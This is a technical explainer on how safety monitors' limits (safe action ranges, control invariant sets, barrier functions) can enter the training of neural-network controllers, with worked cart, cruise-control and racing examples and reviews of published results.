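# Using a safety monitor's limits to train neural-network controllers

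## What a safety monitor outputs and where training can use it

A safety monitor is a function, separate from a machine's controller, that uses the machine's current state to compute which states the machine may enter or which actions it may take. It outputs a limit, which can be a maximum speed, a range of acceleration, or a score and its minimum allowed value. Engineers fit monitors to cars, drones and robot arms. They have particular reason to do so when the controller is a neural network, because they can't tell from a trained network's weights how it will act in situations its training did not cover.

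The trained network, called the policy, maps the observed state, such as speed and distance to an obstacle, to a proposed action. A safety filter between the policy and the machine passes the proposed action if it is within the limits and otherwise replaces it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into three parts: the monitor, a fallback policy that keeps the machine safe, and a rule for overriding the proposed action.

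Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record pairs of states and actions from an expert, such as a human driver, and adjust the network's weights until its output for each state is close to the expert's action, which is called the label. In reinforcement learning, which needs no expert, the policy tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the accumulated reward. Early in training the actions are close to random, so the policy usually breaks limits many times before it learns to stay within them.

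Engineers usually train the policy without the monitor and add the filter afterward. But the limits are often available before training starts, and engineers can use them at several points in training. Which point they choose partly determines whether the network itself becomes safer or only behaves safely while the filter is running.

### Why respecting the present limit is not enough

The simplest limit is a set of forbidden states, such as a cart touching a wall or a drone leaving its permitted flight area. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that enforcing only this limit may not prevent failure, because an action that breaks no constraint now can still lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. A cart rolling fast toward a wall reaches such a state well before it touches the wall.

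The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, the control invariant set, which contains the states from which some sequence of permitted actions can keep the system within the limits indefinitely. For controllers that act in separate time steps, Wang and colleagues give a condition that a designer can check state by state: from every state in the set, at least one action must lead to another state in the set. The next state meets the same condition, so the system can stay in the set indefinitely.

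The control invariant set determines the safe action set, which contains the actions that, in a given state, keep the machine within its limits now and leave a way to stay within them later. Computing this set exactly is often too hard, so monitors are built to be conservative. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes actions that are safe from those a monitor can verify as safe. The monitor may reject a harmless action, but it never approves a harmful one, provided that its model covers everything the real machine can do.

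### A cart and a wall

A cart moves at 7.5 m/s toward a wall 8 m away. Its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². At the start of each 0.5 s interval, its controller chooses a constant acceleration *a* for that interval. Once the cart stops, the brakes hold it there.

At speed *v*, a cart braking at 4 m/s² needs *v*²/(2 × 4) = *v*²/8 metres to stop. At 7.5 m/s that is 7.03 m, so the cart has 0.97 m to spare. After half a second at acceleration *a* its speed is 7.5 + 0.5*a*. It has covered 3.75 + 0.125*a* metres, which leaves 4.25 − 0.125*a*. It can still stop in time if

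(7.5 + 0.5*a*)² / 8 ≤ 4.25 − 0.125*a*

which simplifies to *a*² + 34*a* + 89 ≤ 0. The roots of the left side are −17 ± √200, or about −31.14 and −2.86, and every value between them satisfies the inequality. The brakes cannot go below −4, so the permitted range is −4 to about −2.86 m/s².

| Chosen acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
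| −4 | 5.50 | 4.75 | 3.78 |
| −2.86 | 6.07 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| −2 | 6.50 | 4.50 | 5.28 |
| 0 | 7.50 | 4.25 | 7.03 |
| +1 | 8.00 | 4.13 | 8.00 |

Even moderate braking at −2 is too little. A proposal of +1 leaves the cart more than 4 m from the wall and within its position limits, but a collision is then certain, because the cart would hit the wall at about 5.6 m/s even under full braking.

The filter's design determines how it changes this proposal. Projection replaces an action with the nearest one in the safe action set, so +1 becomes −2.86. The correction, the difference between the policy's proposed action and the action the filter applied, is 3.86 m/s². *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) also describes a filter that switches to a backup controller whenever the proposed action would take the machine out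 of the control invariant set. For the cart, the backup is full braking, so +1 becomes −4.

Hamilton and colleagues correctly explain why a machine needs a stricter set than the states that satisfy the constraints, but their formula for that set requires only that the next state satisfy the constraints. By that formula, a cart moving at 8 m/s, 4.13 m from the wall, would count as safe. After half a second of full braking, it would be about 0.6 m from the wall and still moving at 6 m/s, too fast to stop in the remaining distance. The invariance condition in Wang and colleagues excludes this case because it requires the next state to lie in the invariant set itself.

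In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) do a similar calculation for road traffic, deriving the distance a car must keep from the car in front. This is the distance the rear car covers during its response time, when it may still be accelerating, plus its braking distance, minus the front car's braking distance. For a stationary car in front, a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of +1 m/s² during that time, and the cart's speed and brakes, the formula gives 11.9 m, but the cart has 8 m. They also show how to combine limits. Each nearby car gives an upper limit on acceleration, and a driver who keeps to the lowest limit satisfies all of them.

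Many monitors output a score instead of a range, usually using a barrier function. A barrier function gives each state a number that is zero or positive inside a control invariant set and negative outside it. The monitor permits an action if the next state's number is at or above a floor. This floor rises with the current state's number and is zero when that number is zero.

For the cart, the barrier function can be the spare distance, which is the distance to the wall minus *v*²/8 and is currently 0.97. The range derived above only ensures that this number doesn't fall below zero after the step. If a designer wanted the cart to keep at least half of its spare distance at every step, the range would narrow to −4 to about −3.42, and the filter would intervene earlier. Wang and colleagues caution that a machine can exceed a limit between steps even if it is within the limit at each check. The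 cart avoids this problem because it only rolls forward, so it is nearest to the wall at the end of each step.

### Six points where the limit can act

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed ways of building prior knowledge into a learning system and sorted them by where the knowledge enters: the training data, the set of functions that the network can represent, the learning algorithm, or a check on the finished model's output. A safety limit can enter at all four. Reinforcement learning adds the simulator. The important difference is between a limit that binds the output, so that no choice of weights can produce an action outside it, and a limit that only influences what the network learns.

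Suppose a human driver pressed the accelerator when the cart's distance was 8 m and its speed was 7.5 m/s. The data record would then contain distance 8, speed 7.5 and action +1.

Before training, an engineer can run the monitor over the recorded labels and replace +1 with −2.86. The network then imitates a driver who never broke the limit. It may still break the limit itself, because training reduces the average error over all records and does not force the output to match the label in any one state. Projection also puts the new label on the edge of the permitted range, so a network that misses it by 0.1 m/s² in the wrong direction outputs −2.76, which is outside the range.

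The limit can instead be given to the network as input, so that it receives four numbers (8, 7.5, −4 and −2.86) rather than two. The network can learn to use the range, and it still receives the range in operation as long as the monitor keeps running. It can still output +1, so here too the limit only influences learning.

The network's last layer can enforce the limit by mapping the raw output onto the permitted range. If the raw output lies between −1 and +1, the layer can rescale it so that −1 becomes −4, 0 becomes −3.43 and +1 becomes −2.86. Krasowski and colleagues propose a linear rescaling of this kind for continuous actions. The network then cannot output the driver's label of +1 m/s², and training on that record pushes its output toward the top of the range. The layer needs the current range at every step, so the monitor must also run in operation, and the layer enforces the range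 even when it is wrong.

In imitation learning, engineers can also add the limit to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Von Rueden and colleagues write this loss as a weighted sum of three terms: the usual error against the labels, a term that keeps the network simple, and a term that measures how far the output violates prior knowledge, here the safety limit. The last term needs no labels, so engineers can also evaluate it in states that no expert visited.

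For the cart, the knowledge term could be the square of the amount by which the output exceeds −2.86. If the label is still +1, the label term pushes the output up toward +1 while the knowledge term pushes it down toward −2.86. With equal weights, the total error is smallest at an output of −0.93. With ten times the weight on the limit, the minimum moves to −2.51, and with a hundred times, to −2.82. As long as the label contradicts the limit, no finite weight brings the minimum to −2.86, so the output at the minimum still exceeds the limit.

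The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a deduction from the reward. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) multiply the squared size of the correction by a weight and subtract the result from the reward. At a weight of 1, proposing +1 reduces the cart policy's reward by 14.9. They point out that this doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will always propose safe actions.

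A filter can also run inside the simulated environment. In reinforcement learning, no record exists in advance, and the simulator produces one at each step. For example, the policy outputs +1, the filter passes −2.86 to the simulator, and the cart arrives at 6.07 m/s with 4.61 m left. The limit applies only to the action the simulator carries out, so the network still output +1 and may continue to do so.

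The engineer then has to decide which action goes into the record. Krasowski and colleagues list four options:

- the proposed action, +1, with the reward that −2.86 earned
- the proposed action with a penalty deducted from that reward
- the applied action, −2.86, with its own reward
- two records, one with the penalised proposal and one with the applied action.

The choice of which action to train on depends partly on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy produced, so they need the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions from any source, so they can use either. But a record that pairs +1 with a gentle arrival at 6.07 m/s is accurate only for a cart with a filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy trained behind a filter may grow dependent on it, meaning that the policy behaves safely or succeeds only while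 the filter is active.

The last point where the monitor's limits can be applied is during operation. The filter constrains every action that reaches the machine, but the network learns nothing from it because its weights no longer change.

### Runtime supervision alone

Runtime supervision alone means that the filter acts only in operation, on a policy trained without it. Any use of limits in training has to improve on this baseline. Its advantages are that engineers can attach the filter to any policy, including one whose inner workings nobody understands, and can check the monitor without examining the network.

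Its known weakness is chattering, in which the machine oscillates because the policy keeps steering toward a limit and the filter keeps stopping it. This happens to the cart if the policy always proposes +1 and the filter switches to full braking whenever the proposal is unsafe. The filter brakes for four steps, and the cart comes to rest 0.97 m from the wall. From a standstill, +1 is safe, so the filter allows it for two steps, then brakes hard on the next. The cart never touches the wall, but it keeps starting and stopping until it stands about 3 cm away, which would be uncomfortable for a passenger.

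Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, write that chattering degrades performance and can itself lead to a violation. This can happen because the filter's guarantee relies on a model of the machine and on assumed bounds for the model's error, which may not hold when the commands change very rapidly. The filters they study chatter partly because they minimise the correction for the next time step only, so they may let the machine come very close to a boundary and then need a large correction.

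Sources differ on which filters are prone to chattering. Wang and colleagues associate it with filters that switch to a fallback, and describe the corrections of barrier-function filters as smooth. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that barrier-function filters can chatter too. Both can be right if the filter's design determines how abrupt each correction is, while the policy determines how often the machine returns to the boundary. A filter that looks further ahead can soften the corrections. In flights with a small drone, a ten-step horizon cut the average swing near the boundary from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. But the policy still proposes actions that the filter has to correct, which training could address.

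### Three counts of violations

A claim that some method "reduces violations" can refer to any of three counts:

- Violations during training. These matter most when a policy learns on real hardware, where a failed trial damages something.
- Violations in operation with the filter on. This count describes the complete system that engineers intend to use.
- Violations in operation with the filter off. This count describes what the network itself has learned.

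The cart policy that always proposes +1 shows how much the counts can differ. It causes no collisions during training with a correct filter in the simulator, and none in operation with the filter on. With the filter off, the cart hits the wall after exactly one second, at 8.5 m/s. The two zeros are evidence about the filter and its model of the cart, and would be the same for any policy.

The filter can guarantee zero violations in training only if every trial begins inside the control invariant set. A cart that starts at 7.5 m/s, 6 m from the wall, needs 7.03 m to stop, so no filter can keep it from hitting the wall. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore also use the filter to select starting states, discarding any from which it cannot find a safe trajectory.

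A policy can also have a high count in training and a low one in operation with the filter off. If it learns from penalties alone, with no filter in the simulator, it may collide often during training, especially early on. Krasowski and colleagues note that such methods usually arrive at a safer policy in the end, though without a guarantee. A policy with a low count when the filter is off may still do worse when it is on, because a cautious monitor corrects some actions that were safe, and the abrupt changes that follow can take the machine outside the conditions for which its model holds. Hamilton and colleagues therefore evaluate each trained policy both with and without the filter, which is the direct way to detect dependence on the filter.

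Within each count, "violation" can also mean different things. Some studies may count broken constraints, such as collisions, and others may count actions outside the permitted range. If the cart's policy proposes +1 and no filter intervenes, the action is counted as a violation immediately, but a collision isn't counted until the cart hits the wall one second later. For at least the last half of that second, braking could not have prevented the collision.

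## Vehicle following: limits as a network input and output range

*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) suggests constraining the network's output directly instead of correcting it with a safety filter. The group, from the carmaker Porsche and the FZI Research Center for Information Technology, designed a network called ConstraintNet whose output stays within the limits whatever its weights are.

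ConstraintNet still needs an external source to supply a limit for every input. Brosowsky and colleagues mention a human expert, a rule-based model or a second neural network as possible sources. Their driving example is adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed on an open road and a set distance when a vehicle is ahead. The network handles the second task, vehicle following. It receives sensor readings, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and both vehicles' speeds, and outputs an acceleration. A rule supplies the permitted range of accelerations for each state.

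### How the last layer keeps the output in range

The limit enters ConstraintNet at two points. The end points of the range, *a*_min and *a*_max, go into the network as extra inputs next to the sensor readings. They also go into the last layer, which has no trainable weights. The layers before it output two numbers, *z*₁ and *z*₂, which can take any value. The last layer converts them into two shares with the softmax function:

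*p*₁ = e^*z*₁ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂)  and  *p*₂ = e^*z*₂ / (e^*z*₁ + e^*z*₂)

It then outputs the weighted average of the end points:

*a* = *p*₁ · *a*_min + *p*₂ · *a*_max

Exponentials are always positive, so each share lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the two add up to 1. Their weighted average therefore always lies between the two end points. This holds for any finite *z*₁ and *z*₂, so it is true from the first random weights onward. To output *a*_max exactly, the layer would need *p*₂ = 1 and so e^*z*₁ = 0, which no finite *z*₁ gives. In exact arithmetic, the output can come arbitrarily close to an end point but never reach it.

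For the cart, whose permitted range was −4 to −2.86 m/s², *z*₁ = 0 and *z*₂ = 1 give shares of 0.27 and 0.73 and an output of −3.17 m/s². Raising *z*₂ to 5 gives −2.868 m/s².

The simple alternative is clipping, which replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end point. For a single range, this is the same as projection. Clipping can reach the end points exactly, but it turns proposals of +1 and +2 both into −2.86. A small change in a proposal outside the range has no effect on the action, so the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to measure how the result responds to each weight, is zero.

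ConstraintNet's gradient shrinks as the output nears either end of the range, but it never reaches zero. The output's slope with respect to *z*₂ is *p*₁ · *p*₂ times the width of the range. For the cart, this slope is 0.22 at *z*₂ = 1 and 0.008 at *z*₂ = 5, so learning slows near the end points.

### Training under many different limits

The last layer alone would keep the output in range, but the earlier layers also need the limit as an input because the same shares produce different actions in different ranges. Suppose the right action for the cart is −3.5. The upper end point needs a share of 0.44 in the range −4 to −2.86, but 0.86 in the stricter range −4 to −3.42. A network that did not receive the range as an input would keep its share at 0.44 and output −3.75 in the stricter range, braking harder than necessary.

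For supervised training, Brosowsky and colleagues therefore vary the limit on purpose. For each recorded pair of input and label, their algorithm

- draws a limit at random from all the limits that contain the label
- feeds the input and this limit to the network
- measures the squared difference between output and label, and adjusts the weights.

A record with the label −3.5 might appear once with the range −4 to −2.86 and later with the range −3.6 to 0. Because the label stays the same, the network learns to output the same value under different valid limits.

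Labels that break the limit have to be corrected or discarded before this procedure is used. If the human driver accelerated at +1 where the monitor permits at most −2.86, the monitor would reject any range that contains the label. If an engineer supplied the monitor's range anyway, training could not reduce the error below 3.86. The algorithm would keep increasing *z*₂, into the region where the gradient almost disappears.

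The group tested supervised training on portrait photographs rather than driving. In a 2021 paper with the same title, Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues trained networks to locate the eyes and nose, with a box around the face as the limit. ConstraintNet's mean squared error was 11.2, against 17.4 for a network without limits. This comparison favours ConstraintNet because the box narrows down where the eyes and nose can be. A network with a projection layer, which received the same boxes, had an error of 12.0 and took about twice as long as ConstraintNet to process the test set.

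A network can also receive the limit as an input and make little use of it. In his doctoral thesis, *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments* (2023), Brosowsky merged two portraits into one picture and drew the box around the left face. ConstraintNet located that face's eyes and nose, while the projection network placed them too far toward the other face. Brosowsky attributes this to the projection layer, which leaves any output inside the box unchanged, so the network can often produce the right answer without using the box as an input. ConstraintNet needs the box to produce the right answer. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to assume that a network uses a limit just because it receives one.

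### From distance and speed to a permitted range

The upper limit on acceleration proposed in 2020 was based on the assumption that the vehicle ahead would keep its current acceleration. The following car had to be able to brake without getting too close to that vehicle and without exceeding a maximum deceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cruise Control* (Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues, 2021) replaced this assumption with a worst case, in which the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes fully. The full derivation, given in the thesis, starts from the safe distance of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. It assumes that the car behind accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². If both travel at 20 m/s, the car behind needs 43.4 m to stop and the one ahead needs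 25 m, so the safe distance is 18.4 m.

Below the safe distance, the upper limit is −7 m/s², which means full braking. To keep the car from braking abruptly when it crosses the 18.4 m mark, Brosowsky extends the limit to larger distances. At those distances, the limit is the highest acceleration from which the car, after the response time, could still increase its braking gradually, at 6 m/s³, and stop just short of the vehicle ahead. The limit falls smoothly to −7 m/s² as the distance shrinks.

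The lower limit comes from ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control. It allows a deceleration of up to 5 m/s² at low speed and 3.5 m/s² at 20 m/s and above. With both vehicles at 20 m/s, the formulas give these ranges:

| Distance (m) | Upper limit (m/s²) | Lower limit (m/s²) | Permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.20 | −3.5 | −3.5 to 2.20 |
| 25 | −1.81 | −3.5 | −3.5 to −1.81 |
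| 20 | −4.45 | −3.5 | −4.45 only |
| under 18.4 | −7 | −3.5 | −7 only |

At a distance of 20 m, the upper limit has dropped below the lower one, so the controller enters an emergency mode that replaces the lower limit with the upper one. Any weighted average of the two limits then gives the same value, so the network has no influence on the action until the distance grows again.

### Cruise control in simulated traffic

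The thesis reports reinforcement-learning experiments with four policies:

- an unconstrained network
- the same network with its output clipped afterward, where the training algorithm treats the clipping as part of the simulated traffic
- a network with clipping as its last layer, so that gradients pass through the clipping
- ConstraintNet.

Brosowsky trained each policy six times, from different random starting weights, with the off-policy algorithm TD3. Each run lasted a million steps of 0.1 s, or almost 28 hours of driving. The traffic included stop-and-go driving and a vehicle cutting in or out every two minutes on average. The reward was highest at a gap of two seconds to the vehicle ahead, with deductions for strong acceleration and jerk to encourage a comfortable ride. Each trained policy drove 100 test episodes of up to five minutes.

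| Policy | Mean error in the time gap (s) | Mean absolute jerk (m/s³) | Test episodes with a crash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.29 ± 0.49 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 7 ± 11 |
| Clipped afterward | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0 |
| Clipping as last layer | 0.82 ± 0.49 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0 |
| ConstraintNet | 0.52 ± 0.16 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0 |

During training, the unconstrained policy crashed in more than 60% of episodes at first and in roughly 10% at the end. With their limits enforced, the three constrained policies never crashed in training or in the test. ConstraintNet can't be tested without limits, because its last layer needs a range to produce an output. The clipped network could drive without clipping, but Brosowsky gives no crash rate for that case, so we can't tell whether the network itself had learned to keep its distance.

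All four policies, including the unconstrained one, received the permitted range as an input. The unconstrained policy still had a 7% crash rate, which shows that giving a network the range does not ensure that its outputs stay within it. It is unknown whether the input helps at all, because no policy was trained without it.

#### Against clipping

ConstraintNet learned fastest and most steadily, but by the end of training ordinary clipping had the same time-gap error of 0.52 s. Clipping as a last layer had a larger average error, but results varied so widely over six runs that the difference may be due to chance.

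The earlier results looked much better for ConstraintNet. In the first driving experiments of 2021, Brosowsky and colleagues measured a squared tracking error of 1.1 for ConstraintNet and 4.8 for the clipped network. The clipped network's driving was also far less comfortable. Neither network crashed in the test, while the unconstrained policy crashed in 0.7% of episodes.

Two changes may explain why the gap closed. The thesis uses a different formula for the range, and it gives the range to every policy as an input, whereas the 2021 paper describes it as an input to ConstraintNet only. If the second change closed the gap, much of ConstraintNet's early advantage came from receiving the limit as an input and not from the special layer. Neither experiment separates these two effects.

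The thesis also reports no results for runtime supervision alone. Its clipped policy was trained with clipping, so it had already adapted to the limits. A comparison with an unconstrained policy that was clipped only after training would have shown what engineers gain by using the limits during training.

The settings matter at least as much as the choice between these methods. ConstraintNet's time-gap error rose from 0.52 to 2.16 s with 64 neurons per layer instead of 256, and fell to 0.44 s with 512. Doubling the random variation that the algorithm adds to actions during training raised the error to 1.15 s. Brosowsky reports results for different settings only for ConstraintNet, and other settings might have suited the other three policies better.

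#### Against reward penalties

The unconstrained policy had to learn safety from the reward, which is low when the car follows too closely. To see how safety competes with other aims, Brosowsky trained a second unconstrained policy without the reward deductions for acceleration and jerk. Its crash rate fell quickly to almost zero, but it still crashed occasionally.

So the reward could make the controller safer, but less comfortable. Removing the same deductions from ConstraintNet's reward raised its jerk from 0.08 to 0.73 m/s³, which shows how much comfort can be lost. Because ConstraintNet has the limits built in, the weights in its reward only have to balance comfort against accuracy, and it had no crashes with any of the nine combinations of weights that Brosowsky tried. The comparison would be stronger if he had also varied the penalty for following too closely, since an engineer relying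 on the reward would surely raise that penalty first.

### Newer output layers

Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, tested a similar layer on simulated robots. Their limits describe how far each joint's command may change in one step, so they come from the motors' data sheets and not from a safety monitor. The permitted range moves with the previous command, and the network outputs a number *u* for each joint. The layer computes

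new command = previous command + *R* · *u* / √(1 + *u*²)

where *R* is the room left in the chosen direction. If the previous command was 0.3, the largest permitted change is 0.2 and the joint's maximum is 0.4, then *R* is 0.1 upward and 0.2 downward. An output of *u* = 1 gives 0.37 and *u* = −1 gives 0.16. The fraction always stays between −1 and 1, so the command can't leave its range. This layer also has a gradient that fades near the end points, and Liao and colleagues add a penalty on large values of *u* to keep the network away from them.

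With TD3 on a simulated four-legged robot, the layer had an average return of 4,260, compared with 3,484 for a layer that used the tanh function instead and 1,998 for projection applied after the network. On a simulated two-legged runner, the two layers averaged 4,329 and 4,000, a difference smaller than the spread between runs, while projection after the network averaged 1,484. Neither layer produced any violations.

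Projection afterward did much worse here than clipping afterward did in cruise control, probably because the limits took effect more often. Liao and colleagues chose tight limits and found that the projected policy spent much of its time at the boundary. A filter that rarely acts has little effect on what the policy learns, and this was probably the case in the cruise-control test. The mean absolute acceleration there was about 0.35 m/s², while a car at 20 m/s with a two-second gap may choose anything from −3.5 to 2.20 m/s².

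Limits on several actions need more than two end points. ConstraintNet handles any convex polytope, such as a triangle or a pyramid, by outputting a weighted average of its corners. This fails if the safe action set consists of separate pieces, because a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or right must not steer between the two. The 2021 ConstraintNet paper suggests computing one answer per piece and using the network to select one. *ShardNet* (2026) addresses the same problem with a classification network and a projection layer, for sets of several polyhedra that change with the input. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a projection layer, with constraints designed to keep the machine in a control invariant set.

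### The guarantee depends on the range

ConstraintNet guarantees that its output lies in the range it receives. This strict guarantee is possible because the problem is restricted to this kind of limit. *Enforcing state-dependent action bounds on reinforcement learning policies* makes the same point about upper and lower bounds on actions, and notes that methods for more general constraints typically satisfy them only approximately. ConstraintNet's guarantee does not extend to avoiding collisions, which depends on whether the range is right.

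The range in the first driving experiments used weaker assumptions than the worst case, and Brosowsky and colleagues acknowledged that collisions could still happen in rare cases when a vehicle cut in closely. The thesis reports no collisions with the stricter range, but its simulator places every new vehicle beyond the safe distance, so dangerous cut-ins never occur. On a real road, another driver can pull in closer than the safe distance and then brake hard. The range would immediately shrink to −7 m/s², and braking at that rate might not prevent a collision.

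The derivation also assumes that the car reaches the demanded deceleration within the response time of 0.5 s. The simulated brakes lag behind this. By the formula in the thesis, they make only about 87% of the demanded change in that time. The policies still had no crashes, probably because the derivation is cautious elsewhere. It assumes that the car accelerates at 3 m/s² for the whole response time, even if it is already braking.

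## Simulated racing: limits in the labels and in the loss

ConstraintNet needs its monitor for as long as the machine runs. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) tried to train a racing policy that could drive without a monitor, using a safety filter only during training. They compared three ways of adding the same limits to imitation learning: in the labels, as a penalty in the loss, and in separate training steps that alternate with the imitation steps.

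### The car, the expert and the filter

A simulated car laps an L-shaped track in a little over five seconds. An episode counts as a violation if the car strays more than 0.55 m sideways from the centreline or points more than 90° away from the direction of the track. The expert is a planning algorithm that repeatedly uses a model of the car to plan a short stretch of driving, then carries out the start of that plan. It is fast but broke the limits in 31 of 120 episodes.

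The filter tests an action by simulating the car taking it and then following a backup policy that brakes and steers toward the centreline. The action passes if the car stays on the track for 15 predicted steps, with the track narrowed by 0.02 m as a margin. If the action fails, the filter tests 57 candidates around it and applies the nearest one that passes, which approximates a projection.

With this filter on, the expert had no violations, and its average lap time rose from 5.171 to 5.219 s. All 120 starting states were therefore recoverable, so if a policy leaves the track from one of them, the mistake was avoidable.

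### Collecting data where the learner drives

A policy trained only on an expert's recordings learns what to do in states the expert visited. After a mistake, it is in a less familiar state, where another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the policy errs with probability ε per step in the expert's states, the expected number of mistakes over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε. For an 800-step episode and one error in 10,000 steps, that bound is 64 mistakes, whereas *T*ε, the expected number if the policy stayed in the expert's states, is 0.08.

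Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which repeats the following steps:

- The current policy drives, with the expert choosing some of the actions in early rounds.
- The expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken there.
- The algorithm adds these records to all earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.

The training data then include the states that the learner reaches through its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to *T*, provided the expert can recover quickly from the learner's errors.

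Cao and Borrelli ran DAgger for 300 rounds and kept up to 40,000 records. The expert's weight in the driving was 0.99^*t* in round *t*, falling to 37% after 100 rounds and about 5% at the end. Letting a partly trained policy drive is dangerous outside a simulator. In tests during training, nearly every episode before round 90 contained a violation with every method.

They tested the final policies without a filter, from 120 starting states for each random seed (each repetition of the training with different random numbers). An episode lasted up to 80 seconds or 12 laps. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

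### Violations and lap times

In the table, "weight" is the factor that multiplies the safety term. "Matched compute" means the penalty method took as many training steps with the filter as the alternating method did.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Share (%) | Lap time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, filter off | 31 of 120 | 25.8 | 5.171 |
| Expert, filter on | 0 of 120 | 0 | 5.219 |
| Plain imitation | 55 of 360 | 15.3 | 5.144 |
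| Imitation of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 6.7 | 5.189 |
| Penalty in the loss, weight 0.1 | 21 of 360 | 5.8 | 5.136 |
| Penalty in the loss, weight 10 | 149 of 720 | 20.7 | 5.209 |
| Penalty, weight 10, matched compute | 41 of 720 | 5.7 | 5.192 |
| Alternating steps, weight 10 | 7 of 720 | 1.0 | 5.139 |

Correcting the labels cut violations by more than half compared with plain imitation, but it slowed the car by 0.045 s per lap. At its best weight, the penalty did about as well without slowing the car. At a weight of 10, the penalty made the policy less safe than plain imitation, though one of the six seeds caused almost half of the 149 violations. Alternating steps gave the fewest violations and kept the speed of plain imitation.

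Cao and Borrelli don't report how the plain imitation policy drives with the filter on, which would be runtime supervision alone. An engineer would need this comparison before deciding whether the extra training is worthwhile. The filtered expert's results suggest that runtime supervision alone would prevent all or nearly all violations but make laps somewhat slower.

### Why corrected labels are not enough

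The policy that imitated the filtered expert still left the track in 24 episodes, although all its training labels were within the limits. As with the cart's corrected label of −2.86 m/s², a small error in matching a label can put the action outside the limit, and the imitation loss is the same whether the error is toward the limit or away from it.

More training may not solve this if the network can't fit all its labels at once. Suppose the network can't distinguish two of the cart's states, so it gives the same output for both. The limit is −2.86 in one state and −3.30 in the other, and each corrected label equals the limit. The squared error is smallest halfway between the labels, at −3.08, which breaks the stricter limit by 0.22. An output of −3.30 would be within the limits in both states, but its imitation loss is higher.

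A safety term in the loss can differ between the two directions, because it is zero for every output within the limits and positive outside them. It also needs no labels. Cao and Borrelli evaluated it in 16 states at each training step, and half of those states had no labels.

### Why a weighted penalty leaves a violation

As the cart example showed, such a term leaves a small violation wherever the label lies outside the limit. The size of this violation follows from the loss. Let ℓ be the label, *b* the upper limit, and λ the weight of the penalty. For an output *a* above the limit, the combined loss is

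½(*a* − ℓ)² + ½λ(*a* − *b*)²

At its minimum the slope is zero:

(*a* − ℓ) + λ(*a* − *b*) = 0

Solving for the amount by which the output exceeds the limit gives

*a* − *b* = (ℓ − *b*) / (1 + λ)

This is positive for every finite λ because the penalty's slope is zero at the limit, while the label still pulls the output outward. The output therefore settles outside the limit, where the two pulls balance.

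Cao and Borrelli prove the same result for many actions at once. At any stationary point of the combined loss, the distance from the safe action set equals the size of the imitation gradient divided by λ. If all labels are within the limits, the imitation gradient can be zero inside the safe set, and the bias disappears.

A larger weight reduces the excess but requires smaller training steps. For the cart, each step of size η multiplies the distance to the balance point by 1 − η(1 + λ). With λ = 100, this factor stays between −1 and 1 only if η is below 0.0198; otherwise, the output overshoots further at every step. With steps this small, each step closes less than 2% of the gap to the label in states where the limit has no effect.

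An engineer could also keep the weight moderate and set the training limit stricter than the real one. With a weight of 10 and a training limit of −3.25, the cart's output settles at −2.86, which is the real limit. But the margin needed depends on how far the label lies outside the limit, and that distance varies from state to state.

Cao and Borrelli tested the bias on a double integrator, a textbook system that has a position and a velocity and is controlled through its acceleration. The position and velocity had to stay between −15 and 15, and the acceleration between −1 and 1. A network planned 20 accelerations toward a target at position 14, and the controller carried out the first one. For training, Cao and Borrelli tightened the limit of 15 to 14. Because the problem is simple, they could compute the best safe plan exactly and measure how close each network came to it. The number *c*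 sets how many safety steps the alternating method takes.

| Method | Training steps | Distance to the best safe plan | Episodes outside the true limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 12,000 | 4.24 | 58 |
| Penalty, weight 10 | 4,000 | 0.39 | 49 |
| Penalty, weight 30 | 4,000 | 0.16 | 24 |
| Penalty, weight 100 | 4,000 | 0.11 | 10 |
| Penalty, weight 300 | 4,000 | 0.13 | 2 |
| Penalty, weight 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.19 | 1 |
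| Alternating, *c* = 1 | 1,200 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Alternating, *c* = 2 | 2,000 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Alternating, *c* = 4 | 3,800 | 0.14 | 0 |

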